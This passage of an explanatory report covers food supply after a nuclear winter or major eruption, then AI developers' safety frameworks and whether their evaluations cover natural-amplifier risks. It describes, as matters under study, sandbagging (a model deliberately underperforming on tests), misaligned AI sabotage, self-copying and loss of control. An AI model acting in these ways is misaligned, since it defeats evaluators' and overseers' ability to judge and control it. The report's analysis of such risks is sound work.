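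Shi and colleagues, who work independently of ALLFED, also warn that seed supply could limit food production. In their model, choosing faster-maturing maize varieties as the climate changed raised production by 10% over the recovery period. They recommend preparing kits of suitable seed in advance, according to Crisis Response Journal's *Food production plunges*.

Frost is another limit, as it was in New England in 1816. Turchin and Denkenberger (2025) suggest in *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* that tropical farmers could adopt simple frost protection methods from the north. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand's current output of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war, but that growing more of them could. The study excluded potatoes because frost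 damages their leaves.

### Clearing new cropland

Farmers could partly make up for poor yields by planting more land. *Expansion of Cropland Area During an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenario* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 1.45 billion hectares of other land could grow crops even at 150 Tg. Planting all of it would roughly double the world's cropland.

How fast land can be cleared depends mainly on machinery. If countries shared bulldozers and other equipment worldwide, the new land could meet 34% of the world's calorie needs by the end of the first year. The figure would be 9% if each country used only its own machines, and 13% if exporters supplied extra machines to a few countries. Sharing helps so much because many of the machines are in cold countries, while much of the usable land is in the tropics.

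The paper uses a crop model to identify where winter wheat would still grow, then divides that area by the amount of land the machines can clear in a day. In an earlier draft, Monteiro and colleagues counted only land that would yield at least a ton of wheat per hectare, and assumed that machines would clear grass and scrub first and then young forest, working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The draft found 515 million hectares of suitable land, about a third of the later figure, yet it estimated that countries using only their own machines could feed 20% of people, compared with 9% in the later version. These large changes between versions are a reason to treat the percentages as rough.

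Clearing land also releases carbon and destroys wildlife habitat. Monteiro and colleagues would spare old-growth forest, and they argue that preventing famine could also keep people from hunting species to extinction for food. Newly cleared land would still need seed, fuel, fertilizer and people to farm it.

Some of the new farmland could be in and around cities. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* calculates that growing one person's food energy and protein for a year would take 326 square meters of sugar beet and 18 of spinach, somewhat more than the area of a tennis court. This figure is based on normal yields, so people would need more land if the cold and dim light reduced yields.

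### Greenhouses, seaweed and factory food

A simple greenhouse is a wooden or plastic frame covered with plastic sheeting. It traps warmth but blocks some light, which would already be scarce. Rivers and colleagues estimate that crops would yield 44% more inside than outdoors. Their scenario has 190 million hectares of greenhouses, compared with about 1.3 million in 2019. Factories would have to make enormous amounts of plastic sheeting, and García Martínez and colleagues point out that nobody has tested such a rapid expansion. They cite an estimate that greenhouses could supply about 30% of the world's food needs after the first year. Greenhouse food is relatively expensive, which could slow construction.

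Seaweed grows quickly in cold water and dim light, and needs no farmland or fresh water. Farmers tie pieces of it to ropes in the sea, harvest most of the growth and leave the rest to grow back. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimates that substantial production could begin about six months after the disaster. The limit is rope, because Rivers and colleagues' plan needs about 70,000 tons of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times what factories made in 2016. There is enough raw plastic, but too few machines to twist it into rope. Farmers would also have to dry the seaweed in cool, damp weather. Even with unlimited rope, Rivers and colleagues cap seaweed at 10% of what people eat, because it is hard to digest and contains a lot of iodine. According to ALLFED's summary of a 2025 cost study, farmers could also feed seaweed to livestock and fish.

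Factories can make food without sunlight. Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas, and companies already grow them in tanks to make protein, mostly for animal feed. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that new factories could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years, using mainly gas that producers now burn off, release or pump back underground. The protein powder would cost $3 to $5 a kilogram. If it is about 70% protein, one person's daily protein would cost 25 to 45 cents, which is affordable in rich countries but a serious expense for someone living on $2 a day.

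Paper mills could start producing food sooner. They already break down wood, and engineers could convert them to make sugar from its cellulose. Rivers and colleagues assume that conversion starts after two months and eventually covers two thirds of the world's mills. Sugar provides only energy, so people would need protein, fats and vitamins from other foods.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a harder case, in which farming fails completely. It covers only the United States, on the reasoning that if factories could not replace farming there, they probably could not do so anywhere. It concludes that feeding the country from factories seems feasible with some advance warning, and that bacteria grown on natural gas are among the foods whose production could expand the most.

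### How Rivers and colleagues combined the measures

Rivers and colleagues put most of these measures, but not cropland expansion, into one model of the ten years after a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They took the harvest losses from the study by Lili Xia's group described in the previous section, and used 2020 data for the rest of the world's food system.

The model uses linear optimization, a mathematical method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. The plan here is a schedule of what people eat, store and feed to animals each month. Each month has to satisfy

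food left = food at the start + new food − food used,

and the food left can never be negative. The model then finds the schedule in which the worst of the 120 months is as good as possible. The score is the share of people who could get 2,100 calories a day in that month if everyone else got nothing.

Suppose a country has 12 months of stored food and its harvests meet only 15% of its needs for four years. If everyone eats normally, the stores run out after about 14 months, and the harvests then feed only 15% of people. If the country instead rations its stores evenly over the four years, they meet another 25% of its needs, so it can feed 40% of people throughout.

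The table shows the results as each measure is added to the ones above it. "Simple changes" means that people waste less food, biofuel producers stop using edible crops after six months, and farmers stop feeding edible crops to animals after a year. "People first" means that animals and biofuel producers get edible crops only when everyone has enough to eat.

| Measures | Fed without food trade | Fed with food trade |
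|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Simple changes | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing | 37% | – |
| People first | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

Rivers and colleagues do not report the two missing figures. The result with no measures is close to Xia's figure of 19% under similar assumptions.

Without trade, using existing food better would raise the share of people fed by 36 percentage points, and adding resilient foods (hardier crops, greenhouses, seaweed, wood sugar and bacterial protein) would raise it by another 17. Each of these foods would contribute only 2 to 6 points by itself. Even with all these measures, about 2.5 billion people would have no food.

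With trade, the resilient foods add 40 points. Cold countries could make sugar and protein in factories, and warm ones could grow crops and seaweed, but a country's surplus feeds people elsewhere only if the country can export it. Without trade, a few countries, such as Australia, would probably still have food to spare, but others might run out before new sources were ready. Nigeria, for example, has small stores and a late growing season, so most of the new foods would arrive too late to prevent starvation there.

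The most optimistic result, 109%, leaves little margin. If one twelfth of the food were lost to hoarding, spoilage or delays, there would not be enough for everyone even if the rest were shared perfectly. The result also assumes that somebody has spent between $30 million and $300 million on research and demonstration plants before the disaster. The upper figure is close to the cost of NASA's DART mission.

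### A calorie ledger for the first year

The ledger below is a simple version of this calculation, based on published figures. It treats the world as one country that shares all its food. One unit is a month's food for everyone, at 2,100 calories per person a day. It assumes that people stop feeding edible crops to animals and turning them into fuel on the first day, and that harvests immediately fall to 11% of normal, the coldest-year figure in Rivers and colleagues' study. This immediate fall is harsher than in the crop models, where the worst harvests come in the third and fourth years.

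| Item | Months of food |
|---|---|
| In store at the start | 12.0 |
| Crops, at 11% of a normal harvest | +3.5 |
| Milk from grass and straw | +1.0 |
| Seaweed, at 10% of diets from the seventh month | +0.6 |
| Eaten | −12.0 |
| Wasted, at 8% of the food used | −1.0 |
| In store at the end | 4.1 |

Stored food covers about two thirds of what people eat in the first year, and seaweed, the new source in the table, covers only 5%. Without further new sources, the stores would run out roughly 19 months after the disaster. In the second year, with seaweed now available every month, the world would need another 3.2 months of food from hardier crops, new cropland, greenhouses and factories. In the third year, with the stores empty, it would need 7.3 months of food from them.

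If animals and biofuel production kept using crops at the normal rate, stored food would run out in less than six months, before seaweed or most other new foods were ready. Cutting animal feed early would therefore save more food in the first year than any new technology could produce.

The calculation includes only calories and leaves out the time it takes to move food. Without trade, the world would do much worse, because one country's surplus could not cover another's shortage.

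### Could people afford the food?

Even if the world had enough food in total, some people could be unable to afford it. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) models how farmers, traders and consumers would respond to several years of poor harvests. High prices would encourage farmers to plant more and everyone to use less grain, so consumption would fall less than earlier studies had estimated. But in several scenarios cereal prices rose more than tenfold. At ten times the price, a family that had spent a fifth of its income on cereals would need twice its income to buy the same amount.

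Traders' expectations also affect how many people go hungry. If traders expect the shortage to be milder than it is, they sell their stores too early and people have too little later. If they expect it to be worse than it is, people go hungry while grain sits in storage. Hinge and colleagues found that both mistakes cause harm but that excessive optimism causes more. Reliable forecasts of how long the soot or sulfate would last could therefore save lives.

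Rivers and colleagues leave prices and incomes out of their model, so their percentages would be accurate only if governments or donors paid for the food that poor people could not afford.

### Is the optimism justified?

People connected with ALLFED wrote most of the studies in this section, as well as the trade-network and growth-chamber studies in the previous one. ALLFED reports that four of the ten most prolific authors on global catastrophic risk are connected with it. These researchers often rely on one another's estimates, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Outside studies, including Xia's estimates of harvest losses, Shi and colleagues' maize study and the research from New Zealand, support parts of the case. Independent researchers have done much less to test the estimates of how fast greenhouses, seaweed and factory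 foods could expand. Rivers and colleagues have published their code and country results, so other researchers can check them.

A more serious objection is that the model assumes industry still works. It leaves out damage to power grids and ports, shortages of fertilizer and seed, frozen water pipes and the collapse of banks. ALLFED's own later research suggests these omissions matter. One study found that a war between the United States and Russia might destroy only 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure, but broken supply chains could cut industrial output by 25%. Another found that a severe nuclear winter could freeze water pipes serving more than two billion people. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, even a limited nuclear exchange could overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

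Cooperation between countries is just as doubtful. Governments restricted food exports in 2007 and 2008, in 2020 and in 2022, after far smaller shocks. Rivers and colleagues think that most food trade would probably stop without agreements made in advance, and that if a few large exporters banned exports, most other countries could follow.

They reply that their study asks whether feeding everyone is possible in principle, and they describe the results as a best case. They also argue that preparation could make cooperation more likely. A country that knows it can make sugar from wood or protein from gas has less reason to hoard grain, and one with an early surplus might send food in return for later deliveries. This is plausible, but countries would have to cooperate in the first few months, when governments would be most frightened and the new factories would not yet exist.

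These objections are strongest for a nuclear war. A huge eruption would leave most of the world's factories, ports and governments undamaged, so the assumptions about industry and trade are more realistic. Sulfate would also probably clear sooner than soot. But governments may still put their own people first, as Canada did when it banned grain exports in 1816.

### What pilots have shown and governments have planned

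Few of these measures have had a realistic trial. The growth-chamber experiment did not show that farmers could grow the same crops on millions of hectares. Commercial factories have used bacteria to turn natural gas into protein, but that does not show how fast an industry could build hundreds more during a crisis. Seaweed farms in one part of China grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 in 2011, but Rivers and colleagues' plan would add more than 100 times the 2011 area every day.

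*Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* calls for field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions. García Martínez and colleagues also propose more ordinary tests, such as measuring how quickly farmers can switch to an unfamiliar crop or slaughterhouses to a different animal. These tests would be cheap compared with their possible benefit, and they address the weakest part of the research, which is how quickly food production could adapt.

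Governments have done more to study the problem than to plan for it. In the 1980s, New Zealand funded a study of how a nuclear war elsewhere would affect the country. A US law passed in 2022 requires the federal government to assess global catastrophic risks, including supervolcanoes and nuclear war, and to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. ALLFED has helped write a report on Argentina's food security after a loss of sunlight and begun work with policymakers in Japan and the United States. Among other policies, it recommends national plans for changing crops quickly, but it doesn't report that any country has adopted one.

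Some countries keep food reserves for other emergencies. Finland stores at least six months' worth of grain, and Norway has begun to rebuild a three-month reserve it gave up about 20 years ago. These reserves would help in any food crisis, but by themselves they would not last through several years without normal harvests.

Funding for the research is also fragile. In 2025 ALLFED had to halve its budget after its main funder reduced support. ALLFED describes itself as the only organization that works solely on preventing a global collapse of the food system.

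## Which catastrophic risks do AI developers now test for?

AI developers try to find out in advance whether a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Many publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks they test for and how they respond to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a framework, including the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver.

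AI developers' safety frameworks mostly cover weapons, hacking and AI systems that escape human control. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no category for volcanoes, earthquakes, ecosystems or the climate. Their tests for hacking and biological weapons do address some of the ways a small cause could lead to global catastrophe. A European code also requires developers who sign it to look for further risks.

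### From a test result to a safeguard

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do or help a user do. Developers usually begin with a threat model, an account of how someone might cause severe harm and which steps would be hardest without help. Testers then check whether the model can perform or explain those steps.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. In others, the model attempts a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, or experts try to get dangerous help from it. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and how well other people do it without the model. If 15 out of 50 volunteers complete the task using ordinary sources and 25 out of 50 complete it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

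A low score can understate what a model is able to do. The model may have refused to answer, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have recognized the test and deliberately done poorly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore often use a version of the model with few or no safeguards and give it the tools a real attacker would have.

The developer compares the results with thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described early evidence that a model called Astra might reach Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that it did. With the right tools,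 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the result required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

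Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous level, as an early warning in case a model crosses that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the dangerous level, Google DeepMind has to write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model widely.

These are largely promises that companies make to the public and can revise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a British research organization, notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.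 This concern is reasonable, but under the new policy, crossing a threshold leads less automatically to a particular response.

### What three leading developers cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in early December, has four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.
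- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that could, by design or by accident, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** AI could replace large teams of top researchers, or greatly speed up their work, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

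The tests for the last threshold cover only AI research for now. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress in AI, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the resources behind a model normally became effectively 9 times as large in a year, they would become 81 times as large (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

A developer can also judge that it has met a threshold based on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

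Tests of ability are only part of the evidence on misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about this risk, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that monitoring would probably catch some of the harm misaligned models might do.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, one of its two frameworks, to track three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also studies five "research categories", which it does not yet treat as fully: nuclear and radiological threats, long periods of independent action, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

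OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI does not necessarily test for all of these thoroughly. It is still working out how to assess manipulation and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

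Google DeepMind's framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for automated AI research and misalignment. In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
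| Nuclear and radiological threats | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Mostly exploratory | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geophysical or ecological harm | No | No | No |

A "no" means only that the framework has no threshold for the risk. Anthropic, for instance, also tests its models' hacking skills.

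Other companies made similar choices. Microsoft and Amazon both covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks in their first frameworks, from February 2025. Microsoft also included advanced autonomy, and Amazon included automated AI research. But developers borrow from one another's frameworks, and OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on work by Anthropic and Meta. The similarity is therefore not strong evidence that the list is complete.

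### How large is a catastrophe?

Developers use very different thresholds for catastrophe, and OpenAI itself uses two. Its Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold, covering any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI says the newer Frontier Governance Framework follows the law, while the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own view of the most serious risks.

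Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", but sets no general numerical threshold. For novel weapons, it specifies those that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "severe harm" either, which leaves it room to use judgment but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has applied its standard consistently.

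Most of these thresholds are far below the one that researchers on global catastrophic risk often use, which is the death of 10% of humanity. That is about 800 million people, or about 16 million times OpenAI's legal figure of 50 deaths.

Natural amplifiers fall outside most of the testing because of their causes, not because they do too little harm. The 1967 Koyna earthquake killed about 180 people, and the 2003 blackout killed about 90 in New York City alone, so both would pass the 50-death mark.

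Developers also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice who otherwise had only the tools of 2021. Anthropic compares a model's help with novel weapons to that of the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI. A fixed starting point helps show the total effect of many small improvements. If each model made a task 10% easier than the one before, no comparison between successive models would look alarming, but after ten models the task would be about 2.6 times as easy.

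When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it can consider whether rival models already have the same ability and weaker protections. If they do, its own release might add little risk, but several companies reasoning this way could together add a lot of risk.

### What the EU code requires beyond its named risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, describes one way to comply. These companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

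The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include major accidents and harm to critical sectors, infrastructure, the environment and "non-human welfare".

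They then examine the features of each risk on their list. Two of the features in the code closely resemble the amplifiers discussed in this report. A risk may be "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can set off other risks or chain reactions. It may also have an "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events cause harm out of proportion to their number. Developers also consider speed and irreversibility.

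These features make a risk more serious, but they are not enough to bring it within the code. The risk must also come specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. A risk that any old model or library book creates equally well would fail the first condition. (Developers have criteria of their own for choosing risks, which the next section covers.)

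If a further risk meets the conditions, the signatory must treat it much like the named four. The signatory must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least state of the art, and the code gives 20 working days as an appropriate length for most risks. Qualified outside evaluators must usually test the model too. The signatory may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

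The code requires companies to consider whether what models know about volcanoes or ecosystems creates a risk. It requires a test only if they conclude that it does, and two careful companies could reach different conclusions.

Outsiders may find it hard to check how seriously a company has looked for risks. Signatories report on their assessments to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. A company with a short public list of risks could therefore have examined many others and ruled them out, or it could have hardly looked for others.

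Google DeepMind says it continues to assess whether other areas could produce severe risks. OpenAI describes its four categories as the ones it "currently" addresses. Both statements leave room for additions, but neither mentions natural systems.

### What California's law adds

GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU built on the companies' voluntary frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

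The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and a model contributed in certain ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

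The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the EU code in one important respect. Suppose a model gave someone useful advice for causing a deadly geophysical disaster. If the disaster involved no CBRN weapon and the model neither acted by itself nor escaped control, the law would not count this as a catastrophic risk, however many people died. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exception would probably cover most general knowledge about volcanoes and tipping points, which is in textbooks and journals.

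Anthropic's scaling policy defines "catastrophic risk" more broadly than California does, and the company addresses California's definition in a separate document. Developers can test for more than the law requires.

### Where natural and built systems fit

Among the areas in this report, developers' tests cover infrastructure best. The EU code's definition of cyberattacks includes attacks on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI mentions hacking industrial systems as a possible route to catastrophe. A model that cannot find and exploit flaws in well-protected computers is less likely to help someone disrupt a power grid by hacking the computers that run it.

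Infrastructure can also fail without hacking. The 2003 blackout began when trees touched power lines, and poor voltage control brought down the Spanish grid in 2025. A model that shows little hacking ability in tests could still give a grid operator bad advice. Categories for misalignment and loss of control might cover an AI system that sabotaged a grid it was helping to run. An unintended mistake fits better under the EU code's broader examples of major accidents and harm to critical sectors. The code also treats a model's access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure, as a possible source of risk.

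AI developers' biological tests cover part of the ecological risk, but they concentrate on weapons that would make people ill. OpenAI defines a highly dangerous new threat as one comparable to the agents that US health officials consider most dangerous, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its comparison. Chestnut blight, potato blight and the amphibian fungus do not infect people, so they fit these standards poorly, even though potato blight led to a famine.

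The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is broader and also covers the hostile use of disease against animals and plants. A developer could read "biological weapons" in the same way, but it is unclear from the thresholds whether its tests cover animal and plant diseases. The three introductions were also accidents. OpenAI and the EU code include accidents in their CBRN category, while Anthropic's biological thresholds are about weapons.

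The nuclear category covers only part of the risk of nuclear winter. Developers worry that a model might help someone build a weapon or obtain nuclear material, but the famine studies begin with a war between countries that already have large arsenals. Testing a model's knowledge of weapon-building reveals little about whether AI would make such a war more likely. Tests for manipulation, hacking and misalignment may be more relevant, but none directly measures that risk.

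Geophysical routes to catastrophe don't fit any obvious category. The closest match in Anthropic's policy is automated research, because AI that greatly accelerated work on energy or weapons might also make planetary engineering possible sooner. In this category, Anthropic currently tests only for faster AI research. Its general definition of catastrophe would include a geophysical disaster that destabilized the world, but the policy sets no threshold for one. Under the EU code, such a disaster could count as a major accident or as harm to the environment.

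Slow climate tipping points fit these frameworks least well. A capability evaluation measures what a model would add to the abilities of a particular person or group. Billions of people and thousands of companies push the climate toward a threshold over many decades, so there is no single user whose added abilities could be measured.

### Tests of related knowledge

Published tests from outside these frameworks cover parts of the problem. In 2023 Cheng Deng and colleagues released GeoBench, a set of geoscience questions from Chinese postgraduate entrance exams and American Advanced Placement tests. The models they tested got fewer than half of the Chinese questions right, but those models are now far out of date. GeoBench measures knowledge of the subject, so a high score would reveal almost nothing about how much a model could help someone cause harm.

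The WMDP benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to a safety test. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, and the researchers removed questions that would have revealed sensitive details. This shows that a test can be made public without including dangerous instructions. The benchmark has no section on geophysics, and a model that can choose the right answer from four may still be unable to guide someone through a real project.

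In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published a more realistic test of attacks on infrastructure. It gave AI agents two simulated networks to attack, one belonging to a company and the other containing an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places like factories and power plants. The industrial attack had seven steps. The newest models in the study, from early 2026, completed between one and two steps on average and never more than three. They did better on the company network, where the best attempt completed 22 of 32 steps. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so these results are a poor guide to what the newest ones can do. The test also does not measure whether a failure in the simulated equipment would spread through a real grid.

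## Does AI models' knowledge of such pathways need its own evaluation?

AI developers can test for only some of the harms their models might cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the criteria they use to decide which risks get the most attention. These criteria are a reasonable starting point for deciding whether models' knowledge of natural amplifiers needs its own test, although they don't mention volcanoes or ice sheets.

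### How two developers decide which risks come first

In the February 2026 edition of its risk report, Anthropic argues that studying a few risks closely will produce better safeguards than spreading its researchers thinly over many. It considers:

- whether the potential damage and its likelihood are both high
- whether AI clearly adds to the danger that other technologies and background conditions already create
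- whether history supports the concern (attacks that have been rare or done little damage get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern)
- other factors, such as whether early warning signs are hard to get, which makes prevention more important

OpenAI tracks a risk in its Preparedness Framework if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from advanced AI to severe harm. It is measurable if testers can build an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for that harm. It is net new if the same people could not have done the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. It meets the last criterion if people would feel the harm at once or if nothing feasible could stop it once it had begun.

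A company may still address a risk that does not meet these criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models and products and through investigations of misuse.

Natural amplifiers clearly meet the severity criterion, since the worst outcomes would be far above any developer's threshold. Their likelihood is much harder to judge. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, which is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. If people had a 1 in 1 million chance each year of starting a catastrophe that killed 800 million, the expected toll would be 800 deaths a year. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 80,000, and at 1 in 100 million it would be 8. Nobody knows which of these probabilities is closest, so the calculation could support almost any decision.

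AI's role is also unclear. Most general knowledge about eruptions, blackouts and tipping points was in libraries long before 2021. A model could still add new risk if it let a smaller or less skilled group do something that only a large organization could do before, but showing this would need evidence.

History mostly counts against giving the subject priority. Wartime proposals to use volcanoes against the enemy came to nothing, and hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 for only about six hours. The worst ecological losses were accidents. Anthropic wants a more specific reason to discount this history than a general sense that models are getting smarter.

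The biggest weakness of a separate evaluation is that this knowledge is hard to measure. Testers can give a model a practice computer network and see whether it breaks in, but they have no safe equivalent for natural amplifiers. There is also no accepted account of how a small group could use one to cause a catastrophe. Without such an account, testers would mostly be measuring general knowledge, as GeoBench does.

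These pathways vary too much in early warning and reversibility for a single answer. An ice sheet takes centuries to melt, while a huge eruption might give little warning. Engineers can restart a power grid, but the extinction of a frog species can't be reversed.

On these criteria, natural amplifiers would not qualify as one of OpenAI's tracked categories today. But excluding a risk because it can't yet be measured can keep it unmeasured, since people don't build tests for risks that nobody has studied. OpenAI partly allows for this with its research categories, which cover risks that don't yet meet all five criteria. The first version of the framework, from 2023, also described a dedicated workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of risk not yet on OpenAI's list.

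### The case for a separate evaluation

Models can combine facts from fields whose experts rarely read one another's work. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed how useful such combinations can be. Some papers reported that fish oil helps blood flow more easily, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers painfully cold, often have unusually thick blood. Swanson connected the two findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment, without doing any experiments. A small trial later found that it helped some patients.

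AI models now make their own discoveries in well-studied fields. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found flaws in some of the encryption used online while testing unreleased models. The flaws come from the mathematics, so they had been there from the start, but human experts had missed them. The consequences of public facts can therefore remain unknown for a long time.

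This argument is weaker for natural systems than for mathematics. Nobody can check an idea about a volcano or an ocean current with a proof or a computer, the way researchers can check an attack on a cipher. A model's new idea might be wrong, and a would-be attacker would have no good way to tell.

A second argument is that developers learn little about risks they have not listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) criticizes current methods for selective testing and undocumented assumptions. It calls for assessors to consider how AI might harm society and the biosphere, including through cascades across connected infrastructure.

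Their alternative comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers list the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. For AI, assessors would start from a model's knowledge and capabilities and what it has access to, then trace how each might lead to harm. They would also record their evidence and assumptions so that others could challenge them.

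Because there is little history to draw on, Wisakanto and colleagues estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures. The range widens as steps are combined. If a pathway has three steps, each with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The method is therefore better for showing which steps matter and what the assessors have assumed than for producing a reliable final number.

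*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that planning decisions about what an assessment covers determine which impacts it emphasizes and which people it consults. It also finds little stable scientific consensus in the field. The two papers are not fully independent, because two of the second paper's 29 authors, Wisakanto and Richard Mallah, coauthored the first.

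In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the report's August 2026 edition, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for disclosing so much but worries that naming three threat models will lead the company to neglect others. Anthropic also lists eight specific ways a misaligned model might cause harm and explains why each is unlikely. Thezvi points out that these explanations provide little evidence about unlisted dangers, because the company designed its defenses with those eight in mind.

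These criticisms support looking for neglected risks in general, but they don't show that natural amplifiers are the most important ones to add. The argument from irreversibility applies more specifically to natural amplifiers. If a company underestimates ordinary misuse, it can often learn from the first incidents and improve its safeguards. It could not learn in time from a mistake that led to a global catastrophe, and a short expert review would be a small burden by comparison.

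### The case against

The main barrier to causing most geophysical disasters is physical. An attacker might have to move an asteroid, for example, or run a fleet of aircraft for decades. Even if an AI model filled every gap in the attacker's knowledge, most of the difficulty would remain.

Physical barriers are lower for living things, as the accidental introductions of plant and animal diseases showed. This is a reason to widen existing biological tests, but not much of a reason to create a new category that also includes ice sheets and asteroids.

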